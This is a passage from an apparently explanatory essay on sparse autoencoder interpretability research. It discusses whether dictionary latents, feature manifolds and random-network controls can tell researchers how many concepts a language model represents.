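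Two groups disagree about whether large or small dictionaries contain combinations. Leask and colleagues break the latents of a large dictionary into parts that resemble a small dictionary's latents, and infer that the large one contains combinations. Peng and colleagues instead break a small dictionary's latents into those of a large one, and infer that the small one does. For example, one latent in their 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary fired on texts about mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. They described it as a mixture of latents from their largest dictionary, which had separate latents for these subjects.

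Even if one dictionary's latents can be described well as combinations of another's, that doesn't show which dictionary contains the basic units. "Blue square" is the sum of "blue" and "square", but averaging "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" also gives roughly "blue", plus a mixture of shapes. Peng and colleagues treat the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, and acknowledge that these haven't been shown to be the true atoms. A dictionary of a million latents might split them further.

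Cosine similarities between latents offer some independent evidence that the larger dictionary is less mixed. Molecules that share an atom should point in similar directions, while separate atoms need not. The median similarity among latents for words starting with "a" and for those words' first two letters was 0.144 in the Gemini dictionary with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. But the number of active latents also doubled between these two dictionaries, so size may not be the cause.

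The experiments are also hard to compare directly. Leask and colleagues studied the internal activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B at single positions in a text, while Peng and colleagues studied vectors that summarise whole texts. The average number of active latents in the GPT-2 dictionaries stayed between 35 and 44 while the dictionaries grew 128-fold. Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents in their dictionaries from 32 to 128. If having too few active latents causes splitting, we should expect to see it in the GPT-2 dictionaries, and perhaps in those for Claude 3 Sonnet. Peng and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty for the Claude dictionaries was too high, which would explain why the latents for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco were similar to the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

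Repeating the newer tests on a language model's internal activations, which Peng and colleagues name as a natural next step, would be the simplest way to settle much of this. Until then, their results are good evidence that part of a dictionary doesn't depend on its size, at least for text embeddings, but much weaker evidence that the whole list consists of atoms. In simulations with known atoms and the right number of active latents, 94–96% of latents persisted when judged by when they fired, even with a stricter threshold of 0.8. Only 60–66% did in real dictionaries of 4,096 latents, although the simulations had at most 4,096 atoms to find.

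### Dictionaries with several levels

Another response to splitting and absorption is to change the training so that broad latents have to survive. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. The first m₁ latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, the first m₂ must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

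loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the first m₁ latents, x̂₂ is the one from the first m₂, and n is the number of nested dictionaries. A small additional term keeps latents from dying, and the researchers limit the number of active latents separately.

In the "starts with S" and "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the "starts with S" latent. If that latent fires on the word "short", the dictionary misses only the "short" direction, and its squared error is 1. If the latent doesn't fire, the dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its squared error is 2. The narrower latent can't reduce this error because it belongs only to the larger dictionary. Absorption would still reduce a sparsity penalty by about 0.59λ, but it would now add 1 to the loss through the squared error, so it would lower the total loss only if λ were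 above about 1.7.

Bussmann and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with a hierarchy of features. An ordinary sparse autoencoder missed the broader features whenever narrower ones were present, while the Matryoshka version recovered them with only small errors. Ordinary sparse autoencoders showed the same problem on a small model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent.

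On Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka version had much less absorption than other sparse autoencoders, but its reconstruction was slightly worse. Its performance on practical tests also often held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other versions got worse. This shows that some effects of dictionary size come from the training method and can be reduced.

Researchers who use Matryoshka sparse autoencoders still influence the list, because they have to choose the full dictionary size and either the sizes of the nested dictionaries or a rule for drawing those sizes at random. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the method doesn't guarantee the same latents in another training run or at another level of sparsity. A dictionary with several levels also makes the count harder to interpret. It can list both "female word" and "Lily", so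 the total can include a category and its members as separate concepts.

### Can any method find the true number?

The theory of atomic features defines a true number of atoms only if some dictionary fits every activation exactly. Real dictionaries don't, and Peng and colleagues say that the true number is unknown and probably very large.

The number of active latents is also unknown, and the dictionary size means little unless that number is roughly right. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an incorrect number leads to incorrect features. One suggestion is to look for the number at which the learned directions are least similar to one another, since mixtures of features tend to share parts. This could help researchers choose the number of active latents, but not the total number of latents in the dictionary.

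Some researchers have tried to choose the dictionary size by *minimum description length*, the principle that the best model is the one that allows the shortest description of the data. *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle* (2010) proposed it as an objective way to set the size when sparsity is "a modeling device and not a hypothesis". *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies the idea to sparse autoencoders. If L latents are active out of D, and storing each value takes B bits, the description takes at most about

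L × (B + log₂ D)

bits, because each active latent needs a value and a label that says which latent it is. With 7 bits per value, one sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 needed 1,405 bits per token, while listing all 768 numbers in the activation took 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one latent would then be active, but the formula gives about 2,006 bits, nearly all of them for the label. The shortest description therefore lies somewhere between the extremes.

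This gives researchers a principled way to compare dictionaries that reconstruct the data equally well, but the most compact dictionary needn't contain the network's own units. Describing a picture takes 2 × (7 + log₂ 6), or about 19 bits, with the six separate latents for the three colours and three shapes, and 7 + log₂ 9, or about 10 bits, with the nine latents for their combinations. The dictionary with a "blue square" latent therefore scores better under the formula, even if the network represents blue and square separately.

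The count still grows with the dictionary when it includes only persistent directions, leaving out those that appear at one size and vanish at the next. For Gemini, it was 303 with 512 latents, 2,974 with 4,096 and 15,881 with 32,768. These figures may measure how many reliable directions researchers have found so far, but they don't level off at a total.

Peng and colleagues also compared the two embedding models by checking which latents in the 131,072-latent dictionaries fired on the same texts. About 11,000 latents matched at a correlation threshold of 0.7, and about 27,000 matched at a threshold of 0.5.

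## Are some concepts continuous rather than separate?

Matching latents between dictionaries assumes that each concept has its own direction, but some concepts may not. A language model could represent the days of the week with seven directions, one per day, or it could arrange them in order around a circle that occupies only two dimensions. A list of directions might then contain two, seven or twenty units, depending on how a method divided the circle.

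### When is a two-dimensional feature a single feature?

Any two features with different directions span a plane, so finding activations in a plane doesn't show that they represent one two-dimensional concept. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore define an *irreducible* feature. They treat a feature as a cloud of points, one for each input on which it is active. They allow any rotation and shift of the cloud, and then divide its coordinates into two groups, a and b. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift meets either of two conditions:

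1. Independence: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), so knowing a gives no information about b. The example is latitude and longitude. If knowing how far north a place is doesn't help you guess how far east it is, the two are separate features that happen to occur together.
2. Non-co-occurrence: the cloud is a mixture of pieces that don't overlap, and at least one piece has fewer dimensions than the whole. The example is dog breeds, with one direction for each breed. A text about a terrier has a value of zero for poodle, so the breeds are separate features that exclude each other.

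A set of points spread evenly around a circle meets neither condition. If a point on a circle of radius 1 has a horizontal position of 0.6, its vertical position must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the coordinates aren't independent, and rotating the circle doesn't change that. The circle also contains no straight piece, since a line meets it in at most two points.

Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The *separability index* is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other, across all rotations. The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow band around a line. With their usual band width, an evenly filled circle has a mixture index of about 22%. Seven points at the corners of a heptagon score 29%, because a line through any two corners contains two of the seven points. The days of the week therefore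 make a better case for an irreducible feature if the model also uses the space between them.

### Finding circles among latents

Engels and colleagues first trained small sparse autoencoders on points from a circle. With only two latents, the autoencoder had to use both for each point. One way to do this is to use the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with a fixed vector b of (−1, −1). The point at angle θ then needs the values 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ, which are never negative. With ten latents, the directions spread out around the circle, and only some of them fired on each point. There was no natural choice of directions, since turning all ten by a few degrees would work equally well. (This freedom may be one reason why latents fail to return in a new training run.)

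Latents that cover neighbouring parts of a circle have similar directions, so Engels and colleagues grouped latents by cosine similarity. They then reconstructed activations from one group at a time and looked at the shapes. For GPT-2, they divided about 25,000 latents from one layer into 1,000 groups and inspected about half of them. Three groups formed circles, for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of the 1,000, respectively, on a combination of the two indices.

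They repeated the search on Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 groups in one layer and found circles for days and months, but no other feature that was clearly irreducible.

### Does the model calculate with the circle?

A circle would be useful for questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", because adding days means moving around it. Engels and colleagues tested models on 49 such questions about days and 144 about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly despite its circles, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

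For the two larger models, they trained a linear probe to map the activation for day α, numbered from 0 to 6, to the point

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

They then moved the activation to another day's point on this circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions. If the model uses the circle, its answer should change to match the new day. In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a question about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing the activation's components along the five directions in which the activations varied most.

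The plane found by grouping latents worked too. In layer 8 of Mistral, moving the activation in this plane left the original answer's score 2.01 below the new answer's on average, compared with 2.58 for the ordinary circular probe. When the researchers applied each plane from layer 8 in layer 6, the plane from the latents still gave a gap of 2.32, while the ordinary probe's plane had almost no effect. The plane from the latents was therefore useful beyond the layer it came from, even though no single latent represented the circle.

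These results are good evidence that the plane represents the day of the week, but seven separate points in a plane could produce the same results. Engels and colleagues ran two further tests that bear on whether the circle is continuous. They moved activations to many other positions inside and outside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle. They also gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". "Very early" shifted the activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday, so the space between days seems to represent time of day. However, they only plotted these activations and didn't test whether the model used the shift.

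### Sums of points on manifolds

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, extend the linear representation hypothesis to such shapes. They model an activation as a sum of points, each from a different manifold:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Here mᵢ is a position on manifold i, and fᵢ maps that position into activation space. Only a few manifolds contribute to any one activation. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

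A manifold can have fewer dimensions than the space it occupies. A single angle specifies a position on a circle, but the circle occupies two dimensions. A single number also specifies a position on a helix, which occupies three.

Bhalla and colleagues use this model as a working assumption and don't claim that real networks satisfy it exactly. They found shapes of this kind in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Temperatures and ages lay along lines, years along a helix, and colours on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. When they moved an activation in small steps from the centre of one group of examples to the next, Llama's output changed smoothly. For temperature, they tracked the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning".

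A sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold in three ways:

- In *compact capture*, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on the manifold. The group has no more latents than the manifold has dimensions in activation space, so a circle needs two.
- In *shattering*, each latent covers its own part of the manifold, with little overlap. Seven latents might cover the days, one for each.
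- In *dilution*, several latents fire at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. Twenty latents might cover the days, with four or five active on each, and no small group could reconstruct the whole circle.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that compact capture follows from low reconstruction error under certain conditions. The dictionary must contain k directions that span exactly the k dimensions the manifold occupies. The cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary must also be below 1/(2k − 1), which is one third for a circle, where k = 2. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with a step-by-step search. Real dictionaries contain many latents that are more similar than this limit allows, so the theorem shows that capture is possible but gives little reason to expect it.

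### A test with known manifolds

To see which of the three happens in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations with 128 dimensions. They used 48 manifolds, six versions of each of eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut-shaped surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each activation was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They scaled the manifolds to the same typical size so no shape would dominate the reconstruction error.

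They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on two million of these activations, with 3 to 25 latents active at a time. Then, for each manifold, they picked the few latents whose directions best explained its points and measured how much of the manifold those latents reconstructed.

The result depended on k, the number of active latents. At the smallest values of k, the autoencoders shattered the manifolds. Intermediate values came closest to compact capture, while higher values caused dilution, with many redundant latents active at each point. The researcher's choice of k therefore affected whether a manifold appeared as a small or large group of latents.

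The best value of k is less clear. Bhalla and colleagues report that capture peaked near k = 4, but that the latents' firing patterns fell into clean groups only at about k = 8 to 16. The higher range is easier to understand, because the four manifolds present at once occupy about ten dimensions on average. With k = 4, an autoencoder has only one active latent for each manifold, and one latent can't reconstruct most of the shapes exactly.

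### Dilution in a language model

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For each known manifold, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of the manifold the group explained. The explained share kept rising well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions the manifold occupied. None of the autoencoders captured the manifolds compactly, and the researchers conclude that all of them were in the dilution regime.

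For calendar years, most autoencoders had some latents for the final digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, gives an example from temperature. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fired at one end of the manifold, and one for extreme heat fired at the other. Both labels are accurate, but someone who counted them as two concepts would miss that they are parts of the same scale.

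Dilution is a particular problem for counting because the number of latents doesn't match any simple property of the manifold. It is larger than the manifold's number of dimensions, and it isn't a count of separate parts because the latents overlap.

### Which latents belong together?

Researchers could count manifolds instead of latents if they knew which latents belonged to each manifold. Similarity in direction isn't a reliable way to group them, because latents on the same manifold can point in nearly opposite directions. If seven latents for the days of the week were evenly spaced around a circle, those for Monday and Thursday would have a cosine similarity of about −0.9. A method that links similar latents could still connect these two through the days in between, which may be why Engels and colleagues found the circle, but it would fail if there were large gaps between neighboring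 latents.

Bhalla and colleagues use firing patterns instead. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i fires and −1 if it doesn't, and fit an *Ising model*, which comes from the physics of magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents, and hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires. Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j fire together more often than the rest of the model would predict, and negative if they do so less often. Within a group, compact capture should produce mostly positive values, shattering should produce mostly negative values, and dilution should produce a mixture. A standard algorithm then groups latents that have strong connections, whether positive or negative.

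On the artificial data, the groups matched the known manifolds well even when the autoencoder hadn't captured them compactly. For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on only nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising model and a simpler measure of how often latents fire together separated the three sets most clearly, while cosine similarity between directions failed to separate them. The method recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate groups when applied to a whole dictionary. It also found a manifold nobody had looked for, representing how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

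This method is useful for discovery but is not yet a reliable way to count. Separate concepts that exclude each other, such as dog breeds, can produce the same negative connections as parts of a shattered manifold, so the method also needs to check that each group's activity has only a few dimensions. Dilution also blurs the boundaries between groups. Bhalla and colleagues describe the approach as a workaround until researchers develop methods that look for manifolds directly.

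### How one manifold can use up many latents

A larger dictionary can divide a manifold more finely without adding any concepts. For example, if latents point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1, and the two nearest latents reconstruct each point exactly, the average sparsity penalty is 1.27λ with four latents, 1.05λ with eight and 1.006λ with 24. Adding latents keeps lowering the penalty, but the reductions soon become tiny.

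An added latent can lower the loss either by dividing the circle more finely or by representing a rare feature. If λ is 0.1 and the circle is active on one input in ten, going from four latents to eight lowers the average loss by about 0.00055 per added latent. A latent for a separate feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 0.9 whenever that feature is present. If the feature appears on fewer than about one input in 1,600, using the latent to divide the circle lowers the average loss more.

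Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turn this competition into a general model. An autoencoder has N latents to distribute and gives nᵢ of them to feature i, so as to minimise

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which feature i is present, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on those inputs. If every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough for each. The best solution then covers the N most common features, so the number of latents equals the number of features found.

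When features are manifolds, a larger dictionary may not find proportionally more of them. Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as 1/n^β, where n is the number of latents assigned to it. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, the number of latents in the dictionary. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, a dictionary 100 times larger would find only about 40 times as many features.

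In one simulation, only the most common feature was a manifold. When the loss on that manifold fell slowly enough, a dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features, because about 97 million latents described the manifold. Counting each latent as a concept would overstate the number of concepts by a factor of more than 30.

It is unclear whether real autoencoders behave like this. Michaud and colleagues found that autoencoders could use thousands of latents on some artificial manifolds, and dozens on a plain circle, before the loss stopped improving. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders didn't divide the manifold into small pieces and the loss levelled off early. Points on the circles in GPT-2 also vary in this way, because their distance from the centre reflects how strongly the feature is present, so autoencoders are less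 likely to divide those circles into many small pieces.

Michaud and colleagues also assume in their model that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves only one feature, and they say they don't know α or β for real networks. The dilution in Llama suggests that manifolds use more latents than they have dimensions, so some inflation is likely. Some of the splitting in larger dictionaries may have the same cause. But the dilution doesn't show that manifolds take up most of a dictionary.

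### Discrete states in a 3D model

Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Features Emerge as Discrete States*. They studied Dora-VAE, a network that compresses a 3D object into 4,096 vectors, each linked to a point on the object, and then rebuilds the object from them. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 latents, about eight of them active at a time, on vectors from 53,000 objects. Many of the latents fired in stripes, each covering one or more regions along an axis. Because position in space is continuous, one might expect three features that increase steadily along the three axes instead.

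To test whether these were discrete states, they chose 16 latents for each object and removed each one in steps of 5%, measuring the error in the rebuilt object. Across 848,000 tests, the error usually followed an S-shaped curve, changing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The more a latent mattered to the reconstruction, the more its curve resembled a sudden step. For the latents with the largest effects, the curve usually reached its halfway point when about half of the latent's activity was gone. For those with smaller effects, the halfway point tended to come earlier for some and later for others.

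The rebuilt objects showed the same pattern. When the researchers removed a latent that fired mainly at one end of an axis, parts of objects disappeared and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding there. When they replaced one position latent with another, a cobblestone path moved to a new height but kept its shape.

This is good evidence that Dora-VAE responds to these latents in a step-like way, but weaker evidence that it represents position discretely. If a sparse autoencoder split a continuous range of positions into separate latents, those latents would also fire in stripes. The stripes may also come partly from the way positions are encoded before the network receives them. Finally, a continuous representation can produce a step-like response, just as a thermostat switches on suddenly although the temperature changes gradually.

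The type of intervention also matters. Removing one latent can take an activation off its manifold, whereas Bhalla and colleagues moved activations between neighbouring groups and saw smooth changes. A closer comparison would be to move a vector in Dora-VAE gradually from one position's activation to a nearby position's and check whether the rebuilt shape changes abruptly.

Miao and colleagues' comparison of training runs also fits a continuous explanation. They trained autoencoders on different subsets of the data and measured the average similarity between their aligned directions. With eight active latents, this similarity fell from 0.42 for dictionaries of 256 latents to 0.30 for 512 and 0.21 for 1,024. They suspect this is because there are "many possible tilings" of position. If the network had a fixed set of position states, one would expect larger dictionaries to agree on more of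 them. They studied only one network and plan to test whether the result holds for others.

### One circle or seven days?

A manifold can be a countable unit even if the values along it aren't. The circle for days is separate from the circle for months, and an arc of either is not another circle, so the circles meet Frege's condition for counting. Bhalla and colleagues' formula is a sum with one term for each manifold, so it still makes sense to ask how many terms there are.

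The values on a manifold are harder to count. Any range of temperatures divides into smaller ranges of temperatures, so temperatures fail Frege's condition, as "red" does. English has seven names for days, but in Mistral "weekend" had its own place between Saturday and Sunday. Similarly, "winter" lay between December and January. The number of occupied places on the circles for days and months therefore depends on which words people use, and phrases such as "very late on Monday" can fill the spaces between those places.

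Some evidence suggests that manifolds are more reproducible units than latents. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different kinds of sparse autoencoder, the individual directions matched poorly across them. But on inputs from a known manifold, the latents' combined activity gave closely matching descriptions of where the points lay. The researchers had chosen those manifolds in advance, so this doesn't show that the autoencoders would agree on a complete list of manifolds.

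Counting manifolds also requires a rule for when two of them count as one. Bhalla and colleagues treat years as a single helix, but the autoencoders mostly represented them with some latents for the final digit and others for the decade. If the network stored the digit and the decade in separate directions, and every digit were equally common in every decade, they would be two features under Engels and colleagues' independence condition. The count would therefore depend on how often different years appear in the text. Real features also meet the conditions only to some degree, so researchers have to choose a cut-off.

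Nobody yet has even a rough estimate of how many manifolds there are. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few interpretable examples. Most manifolds may have more than two dimensions, the grouping method may have missed some, the researchers may have failed to recognise others, or there may not be many.

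## Does the network use the units, or does the method create them?

A sparse autoencoder set to learn 16,384 directions will return that many from any data, including random noise. Training lowers a loss, and for any set of vectors some dictionaries give a lower loss than others. Getting a list of directions is therefore no evidence that the network contains separate units. Evidence has to come from comparing the results with what the same method returns when there are no such units.

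*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to predict emotional situations. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by luck. That mistake is easy to fix, but a harder problem in interpretability is that a result can be much better than chance and still no better than the result for a network with random weights.

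A useful control removes only the thing being claimed and keeps everything else that could have produced the result. If the claim is that a network has learned a unit for economic development, the control should use the same text, architecture, autoencoder and scoring, but with an untrained network. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers to find out where a result arises, or use a copy of the network from partway through training to find out when.

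### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model in which they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread
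- the same, but with the trained vectors for word pieces left in place
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each word piece's vector, every time it occurred

Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder. It then judged, from each label alone, whether the latent fired on marked words in new passages.

For the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and the noise version's scores were close to chance. Reconstruction measures also often failed to separate trained from random networks. The gap in label scores was wider for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference for their one-layer model. But a good average label score doesn't show that a dictionary has found learned concepts, because the dictionaries for the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model had good scores too. They were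 also the same length as the trained model's, because the researchers used 64 latents per dimension for both.

The latents themselves did differ. In the untrained model, one fired on the word "papers" whether the passage was about abrasive papers, academic papers or vehicle papers. To measure how closely a latent was tied to particular word pieces, Heap and colleagues took the passages on which it fired most strongly and calculated the share pᵢ of its total activation that fell on each word piece. They then calculated the entropy of these shares, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. A latent that fires on only one word piece scores 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight scores 3.

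Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed lower in the random ones, where latents that fired on many different word pieces tended to have poor labels. Only the trained models had latents that fired on a wide variety of words and had labels that predicted where they fired. These latents are the better candidates for learned concepts, but averaging over all latents hides them. Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of training runs was more sensitive to learning, since far fewer latents reappeared across runs when GPT-2 had random weights.

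### What a random network inherits

A network with random weights still retains structure from the text. Unless researchers add noise, the token "papers" enters the network as the same vector every time, and the network turns identical inputs into identical outputs. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction for "papers" even though the network has learned nothing about its meaning.

Sums of features can also survive. If an activation is z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ and a layer multiplies it by a matrix W, the result is

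W(z₁a₁ + z₂a₂) = z₁(Wa₁) + z₂(Wa₂)

If the input to a random matrix is a sparse sum of directions, the output is also a sparse sum, with the same strengths but new directions. For instance, three rays 120 degrees apart in a plane are still three rays after the matrix stretches and turns the plane, unless it flattens the plane.

Real networks also contain non-linear steps, which may make activations look sparser than the input. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with ReLU. Before this step, autoencoders needed far fewer active latents to describe data made from sparse features than to describe Gaussian noise. In the network's outputs, the difference was much smaller because the noise now took fewer active latents to describe. A random network may therefore preserve sparse structure or add its own, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more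 in language models.

Text may be an especially easy case, because a single word often carries a concept. In chess, a concept such as a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces, depends on where several pieces stand. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

### Dictionaries with random parts

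Another control leaves the network unchanged and randomises part of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active ones. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, which lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features despite having the right number of latents. The fourth kind, ordinary TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible. But when some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in real networks, TopK recovered only 43% and the other three recovered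 7–9%.

They then trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one version, the decoder directions were random and fixed. In another, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. In a third, the encoder weights were random and fixed. The table gives averages over three runs of BatchTopK with about 160 latents active. The last column is the accuracy of a probe that uses only the best single latent, where guessing would give 0.5.

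| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probe on one latent |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Random encoder weights | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Labels were 90% accurate at predicting when the fully trained latents fired, and 88% accurate for latents with near-random directions. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They direct this criticism at the scores and don't draw a conclusion about the method itself.

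The conclusion about the scores seems right, but these dictionaries had learned more than the word "random" suggests. A direction of length one with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where training can make u any perpendicular direction of length one. A latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can therefore move until its similarity to the feature is 0.6, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random starting point having a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. When only the directions were random, training still adjusted the encoder, which determines when each latent fires. This matters for probes and labels because they depend only on when latents fire.

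Random encoder weights are therefore the harsher test for labels, and there the gap was large. Only about 30% of those latents had label scores above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Full training also won most of the comparisons across layers and models. It was significantly better on reconstruction in all 30 and on single-latent probes in 21 of 30. So learning does improve the units, but a respectable score on its own is poor evidence of learning. (With 73,728 latents to choose from, one of them will usually correlate with whatever concept the researcher has in mind.)

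### How many selected latents are false discoveries?

Choosing a few latents from thousands brings back the salmon's problem. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tackles it with *knockoffs*, fake variables that show how often a useless latent would look useful. He took 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and the 512 most active latents from a dictionary for Pythia 70M. The test has four steps:

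1. For each latent, generate a knockoff whose values have the same correlations with the other latents, without looking at the labels.
2. Train a classifier to predict the labels from all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
3. Calculate Wⱼ, the size of latent j's weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. Select the latents for which Wⱼ is at least some threshold t.

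If a latent adds nothing about sentiment, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones lie at or above t. The test picks the smallest t for which

(1 + number with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This gave a threshold of 0.158 and selected 129 latents, so at most 11 others can have been at or below −0.158. If the assumptions hold, the expected share of false discoveries is at most 10%, or about 13 of the 129.

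Enkhbayar infers that about a quarter of the latents carry information about sentiment and the other three quarters don't. The claim about the other three quarters doesn't follow, because a latent can miss the threshold when its signal is weak or when another latent carries the same information. A latent for French text could also be real but unrelated to film reviews. The 10% guarantee is uncertain too, because he generated the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution. Latent values are never negative and are often exactly zero, so the knockoffs don't closely resemble the originals.

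Knockoffs are still a clear improvement on picking latents that look right, because they account for the number of tests. But they can't establish the boundaries between units. If a larger dictionary split a latent for praise into one for "good" and one for "great", both could pass, which would raise the number of true discoveries by one.

### Does a latent fire whenever it should?

Labels usually come from passages on which a latent fires, and these can't reveal the passages it misses. To test for misses, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collect 15 passages that activate a latent, ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones, and measure the share of the new passages on which the latent fires, which they call its *sensitivity*. They give GPT-4.1-mini only the passages, not a label, so an inaccurate label can't cause a low score.

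A miss might also mean that the new passage wasn't actually similar to the latent's original examples. To check, people compared passages with those examples without knowing where each passage came from. They judged 79% of the missed passages indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83% for genuine examples.

In a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, most of the latents tested had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those of a million. It also fell as dictionaries grew in all seven kinds of autoencoder that Tian and colleagues compared, including the Matryoshka version, which is supposed to protect broad latents. These averages leave out rare latents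 and those that need a long context, which together made up 79% of the sample at a million latents.

Misses matter for counting because, by Frege's condition, a countable concept has to separate what falls under it from what doesn't. Suppose a latent's examples are all about watermelons, but it fires on only half of new sentences about watermelons. The latent has a sharp boundary in activation space, because it fires exactly when its value passes a threshold, but no reader can say what distinguishes the watermelon sentences that activate it from those that don't. It may stand for something narrower that nobody has named, or other latents may have absorbed the remaining cases. Until someone finds out which, we can count the latent but don't know what concept it stands for.

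### Removing and adding a latent

All these tests concern what a latent responds to. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activation and see what happens. In *ablation*, they run the network up to the chosen layer, calculate latent i's value zᵢ, and subtract its contribution:

x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ

Then they run the remaining layers on x′ and compare the output with the original. Subtracting only this term leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place, so the error can't cause the difference. In *steering*, they add the direction instead:

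x′ = x + c dᵢ

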